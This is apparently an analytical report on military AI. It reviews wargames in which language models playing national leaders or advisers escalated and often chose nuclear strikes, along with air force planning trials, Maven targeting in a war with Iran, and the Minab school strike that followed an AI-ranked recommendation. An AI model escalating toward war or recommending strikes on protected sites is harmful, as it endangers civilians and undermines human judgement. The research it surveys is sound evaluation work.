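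CSIS argues that the first-round result runs counter to claims that AI creates a security dilemma, but the game was a poor test of those claims. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and CSIS acknowledges that it had no comparison group facing a rival without it. Purple also followed a script and escalated regardless of what Green did, whereas in a security dilemma each side responds to the other. With only 29 players, the game was also too small to reveal a small effect.

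The players faced something like a security dilemma. They wanted more surveillance near Purple, partly to find out how it was using AI. Some worried that Purple would feel pressured to deploy forces in response, but the players decided the information was worth the risk.

The third-round result is more useful to a planner. If people attack harder when they do not understand a rival's software, then secrecy, which protects a technical lead, could also make an opponent more aggressive once fighting starts. Ignorance may also affect what people attack. Informed players talked about disrupting Purple's decision-making to slow the crisis, while uninformed players preferred to destroy its weapons, although the difference in their choices was not statistically significant. Some players also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms giving worse advice based on old information.

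In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) describe a larger game with an AI weapon at the centre of the crisis. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or research and formed them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in an imagined 2026 standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

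In the first move, teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and separately varied how well the crew had trained with it. In the second move, whatever the team had advised, the president had used the weapon, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then varied whether China wanted to escalate or to keep the status quo.

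China's attitude changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. That is worrying if it holds more widely, because an imperfect weapon is much safer with a commander who takes its flaws into account. But each comparison had only about 24 teams on either side. For an option that half the teams chose, only a difference of almost 30 percentage points would have been statistically significant by the usual test, so the teams could have been moderately more careful with the inaccurate weapon without the difference being detected.

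The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran another game, a tabletop exercise about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the experts who took part wanted the United States and its allies to adopt new safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then broke them. In the terms of the formal models, they thought caution was the better choice whatever the rival did. However, they were discussing rules for avoiding accidents, and might have answered differently about giving up a weapon.

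### Language models in the experts' seats

Lamparth and colleagues also ran their Taiwan game with three OpenAI models. Each model wrote out a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. The table compares the models with the human teams. The last two columns show how likely a team was to act aggressively in the second move, depending on what it had done in the first.

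| Players | Actions (of 21) chosen about as often as by humans | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human teams | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, matched the human experts on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon run fully automatically. The count of matches gives every action equal weight, so a model could match the experts on 20 actions and still differ on the one that starts a war.

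The models responded to instructions in unexpected ways. When the researchers added the president's three priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's behaviour. An officer who asked one of these models what a cautious staff and a bold staff would each recommend might well have received the same plan for both. The imaginary advisers also rarely disagreed with one another.

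Lamparth and colleagues expected later models to hold better discussions. They also cite a much older case, when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, and play became more "rational" and nuclear use rose.

### Language models as heads of state

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which eight imaginary nations, each controlled by a copy of the same language model, chose among actions ranging from diplomatic messages to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated at least some of the time. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Discover correctly reported that the models escalated even from seemingly neutral situations. The simulations had no human players, so they cannot support Discover's other claim, that the results suggested AI was more likely than people to choose the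 nuclear option.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time.

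Payne scored escalation on a ladder of 30 actions. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a single battlefield nuclear strike 450 and full nuclear war 1,000. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not their scores. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead won the game.

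The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Battlefield nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the 450 line in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. In the exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is the share of games in which both sides made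 nuclear signals, a milder step than crossing the 450 line.

Payne may have slightly overstated the rate of nuclear use by counting every action scored 450 or more as use. The actions scored 850 and 950 are only threats to destroy cities. States made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and no one used a nuclear weapon afterwards, the rate of actual use would be 17 in 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

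No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18% of those at or above the 450 line.

The game pushed players towards escalation. Under its rules, a side lost territory if it conceded while its rival pressed on. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. In one of the seven scenarios, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". People given those instructions might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne did not have a human group play the game.

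GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and crossed the 450 line in only one. With one, it won six of eight games and crossed the line in all eight. The games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening stories, and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two effects. However, one of those stories was about mining permits and did not mention a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 still reached at least 450 in both games that used it. The deadline, or the winner-takes-all prize that came with it, therefore probably mattered. A tester who used only scenarios without deadlines would have judged the model much safer than it was.

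Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from the game's accident rule, which gave any nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of battlefield strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Both actions were already near the top of the ladder, and an accident turned each into an attack on the enemy's capital and population. The opponent could see the attack but not that it was an accident.

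*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that usually ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining, with any nuclear use limited to military targets. All of Payne's games, however, produced a winner. The difference probably reflects the rules at least as much as the models, because Payne decided games on territory, which left little room for a draw.

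### What moves a model towards war or restraint

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design that makes causes easier to identify. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war, a humanitarian intervention and the defence of an island partner. In each, he varied seven facts, such as expected casualties and the chance of quick victory. Each fact had two possible values, for 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. He presented each combination to GPT-4o mini 100 times and asked it to rate support for invasion from 0 to 100.

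The average answer was 35. Raising public support for the war at home from 25% to 65% added about 26 points, and a high chance of victory added about 23. Averaged over the other facts, the answer was therefore about 59 when support and the chance of victory were both high, and about 11 when neither was. International condemnation took off almost 10 points. Military deaths and economic damage each took off less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect.

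The choice of model could matter more than any of these facts. Chupilkin repeated the experiment with other models, and their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A government that changed its supplier could therefore get quite different advice about the same war.

Chupilkin found that a closing window of opportunity rarely had a significant effect on its own, which seems to contradict Payne's result on deadlines. But the window in Chupilkin's text was one line in a list of seven, and nothing happened when it closed, whereas Payne's deadline ended the game and the side that was behind lost. Models may respond much more strongly to a deadline that means defeat than to a remark that time is short. More sophisticated models in Chupilkin's set, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, also gave the closing window more weight, so the difference between the two results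 may partly reflect how capable the models were.

A third study, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), built 1,535 scenarios on simple games from game theory. One of them, put to 15 models, presents an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or deploy them rapidly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

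The models were similarly split across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was better for both sides 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time, with an average of 47% across the 15 models. A model that accelerates in such a game gets its own side the higher payoff whatever the other side does. GPT-5.2's choices are harder to justify. It cooperated in only 31% of stag hunts, where cooperation is best for each side if the other can be trusted, but in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation is never best for the side choosing it. If Washington and Beijing consulted different models about the same facts, one could be advised to show restraint and the other advised against it.

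These results become outdated quickly. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. None of these studies covers the models released in late 2026, which may behave differently.

In these simulations, a model plays a head of state and decides alone, and nobody can overrule it. Armed forces do not currently use AI this way, and their decision-support tools leave the choice to an officer. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

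Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation, which they present as plausible but unproven. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private, so those doubts never reach a model's training data. If this explanation is right, the problem would remain even if a model only gave advice, because a planning assistant has learned from the same books. Much would then depend on whether the officer reading its advice is willing to reject it.

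### Whether people over-trust a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when one's own judgement or other evidence is better. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

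People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Many of GenAI.mil's million users are probably now in the middle group. A short introductory course could make over-reliance more common by moving the least experienced staff into that group.

Over-trust can cancel out an improvement like the one that would have raised the DASH planning tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Suppose a careful officer catches 80% of bad plans and a trusting one catches 40%. If the tool produces 100 plans at 70% validity, 30 are bad and the careful officer lets 6 through. At 90% validity, only 10 are bad, but the trusting officer also lets 6 through. If the improvement made the officer more trusting, the Air Force would get more valid plans but carry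 out just as many bad ones.

The participants in this experiment were ordinary adults, and officers may be warier. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and found that their trust in an AI system depended partly on whether it was lethal and how closely people oversaw it. But officers who express sensible doubts in a questionnaire may still accept a recommendation when they have two minutes to decide. In the Taiwan game, directly warning experienced teams that their weapon was inaccurate made no detectable difference to the rules they set.

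### Whether a rival's programme raises support for AI weapons

An earlier pair of survey experiments tested the first step of the arms-race objection. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that American respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops.

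Horowitz's experiment is better evidence of a reaction than the budget data, because he controlled what respondents knew about the rival. It is still only indirect evidence about decisions to field weapons. Voters do not set test schedules, and the respondents were asked about a technology few of them had thought about, ten years before the Pentagon's current orders. An arms race also requires the same response from the other side, and a survey of Americans cannot show how China would respond.

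The players in the CSIS game were more like the people who make such decisions, since they had worked in national security for at least a decade. But CSIS tested how their knowledge of a rival's AI affected their moves in a crisis, and did not ask whether they wanted to buy or field more AI themselves. The two results could easily both be right. People might respond to a rival's programme over several years, through votes and budgets, and still be cautious in a crisis where the immediate danger is war.

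In another experiment, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that a nuclear threat could be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader who made it had given up some control. Players in RAND's game had similarly used autonomy to signal resolve. A government might therefore hand decisions to machines to frighten its rival, even if doing so would not improve performance and its own testers advise against it.

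### What the experiments cannot settle

Time and information mattered in all the games that varied them or made them central. Machine speed caused problems in RAND's game, uncertainty about a rival's software made the CSIS players more aggressive, and deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 behaved. Officers in a real crisis would probably face all three pressures at once. A planner could reduce some of that pressure with little effort, for example by agreeing on how to tell a rival that an incident was an accident.

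The experiments' results differ most on nuclear weapons. Human players in the CSIS game stayed below the nuclear threshold under heavy attack, while the models in Payne's game crossed it almost every time. The two games had different rules, and only Payne's rewarded the player who escalated further, so these results don't by themselves show that people are more restrained than models. When Lamparth and colleagues gave people and models the same game, the differences were smaller and depended on the model. To learn how much of the nuclear use came from the models, researchers would have to put experienced officers through Payne's game with the same prompts and scoring.

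No experiment reproduces the conditions commanders would work under. Players know that nobody will die and that the game will soon end. They usually encounter the imaginary weapon or adviser for the first time that day, whereas an officer might have used the same software for a year and seen it be right several hundred times. Automation bias tends to grow through this kind of experience. A more realistic test would let officers use a tool for months and then, without warning, have it give bad advice.

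The players also come mostly from one side. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective, and CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States. A Chinese officer whose superiors bought decision-support software because they doubt his judgement might find it much harder to overrule the software than an American player does in a seminar room. The Pentagon cannot invite such officers to a wargame to test this.

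## Field trials and wartime use: what adoption has delivered

The US Air Force has compared planning software with human crews several times since April 2025, and American forces used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The software clearly saved time in both settings. There is much less evidence that it improved decisions. In Iran, old data and, by several accounts, haste led to a strike on a school.

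### The DASH experiments

The Air Force divides the work of commanding a battle into 52 choices, and each of the early DASH experiments focused on one of them. Within about two weeks, software teams watched a crew make the choice without AI, wrote a tool to help, and gave it to the crew in a simulated battle.

The first DASH, in April 2025, focused on identifying which actions towards a given unit or object, from attacking it to rescuing it, are possible, permissible and desirable, according to MilitarySpot. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial analysis, which found that staff made decisions faster with AI and with no loss of quality. Some of the gain may have come from practice,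 because the run with AI came second.

| Run | Task | Reported speed | Reported quantity | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about a unit or object | Seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on a par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 10 options against 3, or 30 times as many | Errors on a par with humans, but one tool only about 70% valid |
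| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a course of action | Under 1 minute against about 19 | No figure | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six jobs in the time of one | No figure | No figure |

Officials gave quite different figures for how much faster the software was at the second DASH. A Space Force general on the project told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took 8 seconds to do what otherwise took 16 minutes, which would make it 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the experiments, said it was 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Ohlund may have included the time the crew took to choose among the options, which would make his figure more useful.

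The two most prolific tools each produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read all those for one problem. The tools ranked their options, so in practice the officer would look at the first few, and a wrong option at number 200 would do no harm. But the 70% figure covers all of a vendor's recommendations, and the Air Force gave no separate rate for the top-ranked ones.

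Some of the mistakes were basic. The general gave the example of a tool that could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, through which such sensors work poorly. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left "not enough time to build in the checks and balances". This is fairly direct evidence that haste reduces reliability, although the Air Force had chosen a short schedule because this was an experiment and nobody was going to fly the plans.

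### How far to trust the 97%

The most impressive result came from the third DASH, where the U.S. Air Force reported that the best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid, about twice the human rate. Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The crews were mostly trained for air operations but had an hour to solve problems involving ships and electronic warfare, while organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.

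The crews and the software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The crews forgot or misremembered some of the material, while the best tools retained all of it. This is an advantage that would also matter in a major war, where officers would face unfamiliar problems too. But the company behind the winning tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The reported planning time does not include this work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war each time the briefing changed.

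The 97% is also the best score among tools from seven teams, and picking the best result exaggerates quality. Suppose all seven tools had a true rate of 85% and each drew up 30 plans. The highest score would then average about 93% by luck alone. The Air Force ran the experiment and scored the results itself, and it has not said how many plans it scored or how the other tools did.

Weather was a weak point in the second experiment, but the third did not test it properly. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. A tool could therefore score 97% and still make the kind of mistake about cloud that the general had described.

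Even the time saved depends on how much work officers must do on the software's plans. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan that took one minute to generate, the total is six minutes instead of 19. That is a saving of 68%, compared with 95% if only the software's time is counted. One participant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions", which suggests that officers would have to finish many of them as well as check them.

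### The runs in 2026

None of the six companies' tools from the third DASH was ready for operational use, and drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. In May 2026 the Air Force therefore began to link steps. In the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, one tool identified objects, a second matched weapons to them and a third drafted plans. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

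Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, which includes his estimate, reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's official account of a later DASH, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures.

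Errors can build up when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects errors in between, about 91% of the final plans will be sound. The figure falls to 67% with 13 steps. People would catch some of these errors, but each check takes time, so a crew has to decide how much of the time saved to use for checking. The error rates missing from MASH therefore matter more than the speed figures.

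Crews also have to avoid trusting the tools too much or too little. Operators at the third DASH began sceptical and grew more confident over the two weeks, which the Air Force presented as progress. But people with a little experience of AI readily accept its advice, so growing confidence is progress only if the tools are reliable enough to justify it. Too little trust has also been a problem. In a test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone.

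### From sensor data to a strike

Unlike the DASH tools, the Maven Smart System is already in routine use. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and a claim by Palantir, its main contractor, that the number doubles every six months. The route from raw data to a strike at US Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, has roughly six stages:

1. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals supply data to Maven. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
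2. Computer-vision models label likely objects in the imagery, and analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. Intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, along with "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.
4. Maven proposes targets and ways to attack them. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to each target, such as bunker-busters for buried facilities.
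5. Planners assemble the targets into a war plan, which operations staff break down into orders for aircraft, usually about two days ahead.
6. The chain of command approves the strike, and analysts examine the damage afterwards.

Hvylya describes the database and the planning stages, and CSIS describes most of the software. Maven replaced the work of moving information between stages more than it replaced the people at each stage. Officials previously had to copy detections by hand across eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day. If he is roughly right, software could save a lot of time without being any better than an analyst at interpreting images.

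Claude ran Maven's language functions, a narrower role than some early reports suggested (Defense One, 2026). According to CSIS, those functions let analysts query the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. But the *Washington Post*, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven "powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them. The war began one day after the president ordered a stop to the use of Anthropic's products.

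### Where the claimed savings come from

The claim that 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the system and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The study examined how the Army had built Maven and omitted details of the system's performance because they were too sensitive to publish. By 2026, CSET was repeating the comparison in a summary that no longer mentioned that the Maven figure came from exercises.

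Other claims have weaker origins. Rudaw repeats two of them, one from the *Washington Post* and one from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer.

| Claim | Who made it | Implied gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people did the work of 2,000 | Probasco, from interviews and exercises | 100 times fewer staff |
| Computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and language models five times faster again | An unnamed official, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson | 50 times faster |
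| Maven went from under 100 targets a day to 5,000 | The *Washington Post* | More than 50 times as many |
| One person did in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 | Sankar, whose company sells Maven | 650 to 1,300 times less labour |

The second and third claims imply almost the same gain, so they may come from the same people and should perhaps count as one piece of evidence. Sankar's claim is much larger than the others, and he benefits most if it is believed. Still, all four claims indicate a saving in labour, and a large one is plausible given how much of the old work was copying, though its size is much less certain.

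Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited in Air Force Times. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but no newer figures are public.

Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects in the time an analyst takes to label 100. At 60% accuracy, the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong, while the analyst, at 84%, gets 84 right and 16 wrong. The software is far more useful than the analyst if a commander has people to check its labels, but without those checks its 400 errors make it far more dangerous. Army leaders hoped Maven would let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, which would give each person in a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision.

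Maven's developers found a way to work quickly without giving up testing. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps improved the system in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that progressed from simulations to live fire against practice targets. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to correct it. This is some of the better evidence that speed and caution can be compatible, but the approach depended on officers who understood the software and had time between exercises to fix it.

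### The war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 and said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, DefenseScoop reported. The White House later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

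Judging by these numbers, choosing targets does not seem to have held the campaign back. The White House total averages about 340 targets a day. If Maven could really process 5,000 a day, it could process targets nearly 15 times as fast as the armed forces could use the results. Missiles, aircraft and crews were probably the tighter limits. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* notes that after the war the Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk production, but concedes that there is no evidence that targeting software caused the demand.

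If so, commanders could have spent much longer checking most targets without striking any fewer. Speed still matters for a mobile missile launcher, which may move within minutes. But a naval base or factory will be in the same place next week, so commanders could use the time the software saves to confirm that the site's use hasn't changed.

Faster decisions can be worse, and even good targeting decisions may do little to win a war. The count of targets doesn't show how many of the strikes hit what planners thought was there, whether the damage lasted, or whether Iran's government changed its policy as a result. The *Washington Post*'s sources said that the pace had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which would be a military gain, but they did not say how much of that gain came from AI. Israel was also attacking, and the United States already had a far stronger air force than Iran.

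The people who know most about how these tools performed have said little that outsiders could check. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor (2026) asked. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar predicted that people would remember the war as the first large operation truly driven by AI. The Air Force's special operations commander said another AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury (Seck, 2026). The commander may well be right, but checking the claim would require knowing how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool.

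### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016.

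*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises American reporting from September that gives the fullest account of what the Pentagon's investigators found. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the school. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Seven years later, the main database still listed the school as a military site.

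Investigators also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff and Palantir had apparently each assumed that the other was checking the information about potential targets. The staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence.

Three sources gave CNN a somewhat different account, reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a different program from Maven, or if different people saw them. The difference matters for preventing another such strike because better software would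 help staff who received no warning but do little for officials who ignored one.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* held people responsible, while Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could be true. If a database lists a school as a naval base, software that ranks its entries can put the school near the top, and a person who sees only that entry has little reason to object. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, human approval is a weak safeguard when the person relies on the same wrong information as the software.

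The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so the exact part AI played remains unsettled. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) used the evidence then available to examine whether the strike had broken the laws of war.

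Minab supports both sides of the argument about speed. The Air Force wants to link its own data, and linking two databases might have saved the school, so slow adoption of routine data science was part of the problem. But the Pentagon had also put fast targeting software on top of records it had not repaired. An old error that might once have waited months for someone to act on it could now reach a strike list within days.

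The haste was also partly a choice, because the United States and Israel decided when to start the war. If 50 analysts had each re-checked ten old records a day, they could have covered the first day's 1,000 targets in two days. A delay might have reduced the element of surprise, and the analysts may have been busy with other work, but two days is short compared with the seven years the note had existed.

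Some of the causes had nothing to do with AI. In 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). It might not have saved this school, but its end means that a comparison of strikes before and after the adoption of Maven would also pick up the effect of having fewer people whose job was to protect civilians.

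Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder describes one possible check, in which software compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and sends anything odd to a person. This seems sensible and cheap. If 130 of 13,000 targets had out-of-date records, and people caught half of them while software caught 90%, people alone would miss 65 and software alone would miss 13. Together they would miss six or seven, provided their misses were independent. If people stopped looking because they relied on the software, the number missed would rise to 13.

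### Ukraine and the spread of lessons

American forces first used Maven in support of Ukraine, in 2022. The war there also shows how AI performs against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, and both armies jam the signal. One answer is software that, when the link fails, keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous. Another answer is to steer the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect and needs no AI.

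Finding targets automatically is harder. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This caution deserves some weight because Ukrainian companies have good reason to want more autonomy if it works.

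The case for speed is strongest when an enemy keeps adapting. Suppose a tool finds 80% of targets when its developers finish it and loses 10 percentage points a month as the enemy improves its camouflage. It would average 65% if the developers retrained it every three months and 75% if they retrained it monthly. A month of testing before each release would take 10 points off either average, because the enemy would be adapting during the tests. A force facing such an enemy needs to test quickly and keep testing tools already in service, since a tool that passes its tests may fail them a few months later.

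Other states learn from these wars. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition between the great powers. They are more confident about the direction of this effect than about its size. They also think the effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new tools favour attack or defence. Iran has now been the target of a campaign planned with Maven, and what it learned about hiding from American sensors could be valuable to China.

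The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests that a state with a small nuclear arsenal may decide it needs more launchers and decoys if it sees a rival's software process thousands of targets. This would support the first step of the arms-race objection, but it is a prediction, and the institute gives no example of a state that has already done so. Salesmen may make this response more likely. Al-Monitor quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, describing "a have, have-not world" in which a faster system makes an adversary obsolete. Even if American buyers hear this as a sales pitch, Chinese planners might treat it as a reason to speed up their own work.

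### What auditors and outside researchers found

In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office reviewed the wider effort to connect American sensors, weapons and commanders. According to CSIS, it found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set specific goals for tracking progress. It also found that the services were duplicating one another's efforts, that restrictive rules kept them from sharing data, and that they had "limited awareness" of the lessons from each other's experiments. Some of this may have improved, since the audit came before most of the DASH runs and before the Pentagon moved Maven to the CDAO.

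CSET reached a similar conclusion about data in 2026 after studying two jobs that software like Maven might speed up: supplying ammunition to Army artillery units and planning daily air missions, which currently takes 72 hours. In both cases the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which was in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself. DASH participants had the same trouble on a smaller scale. One officer said the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message, a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better.

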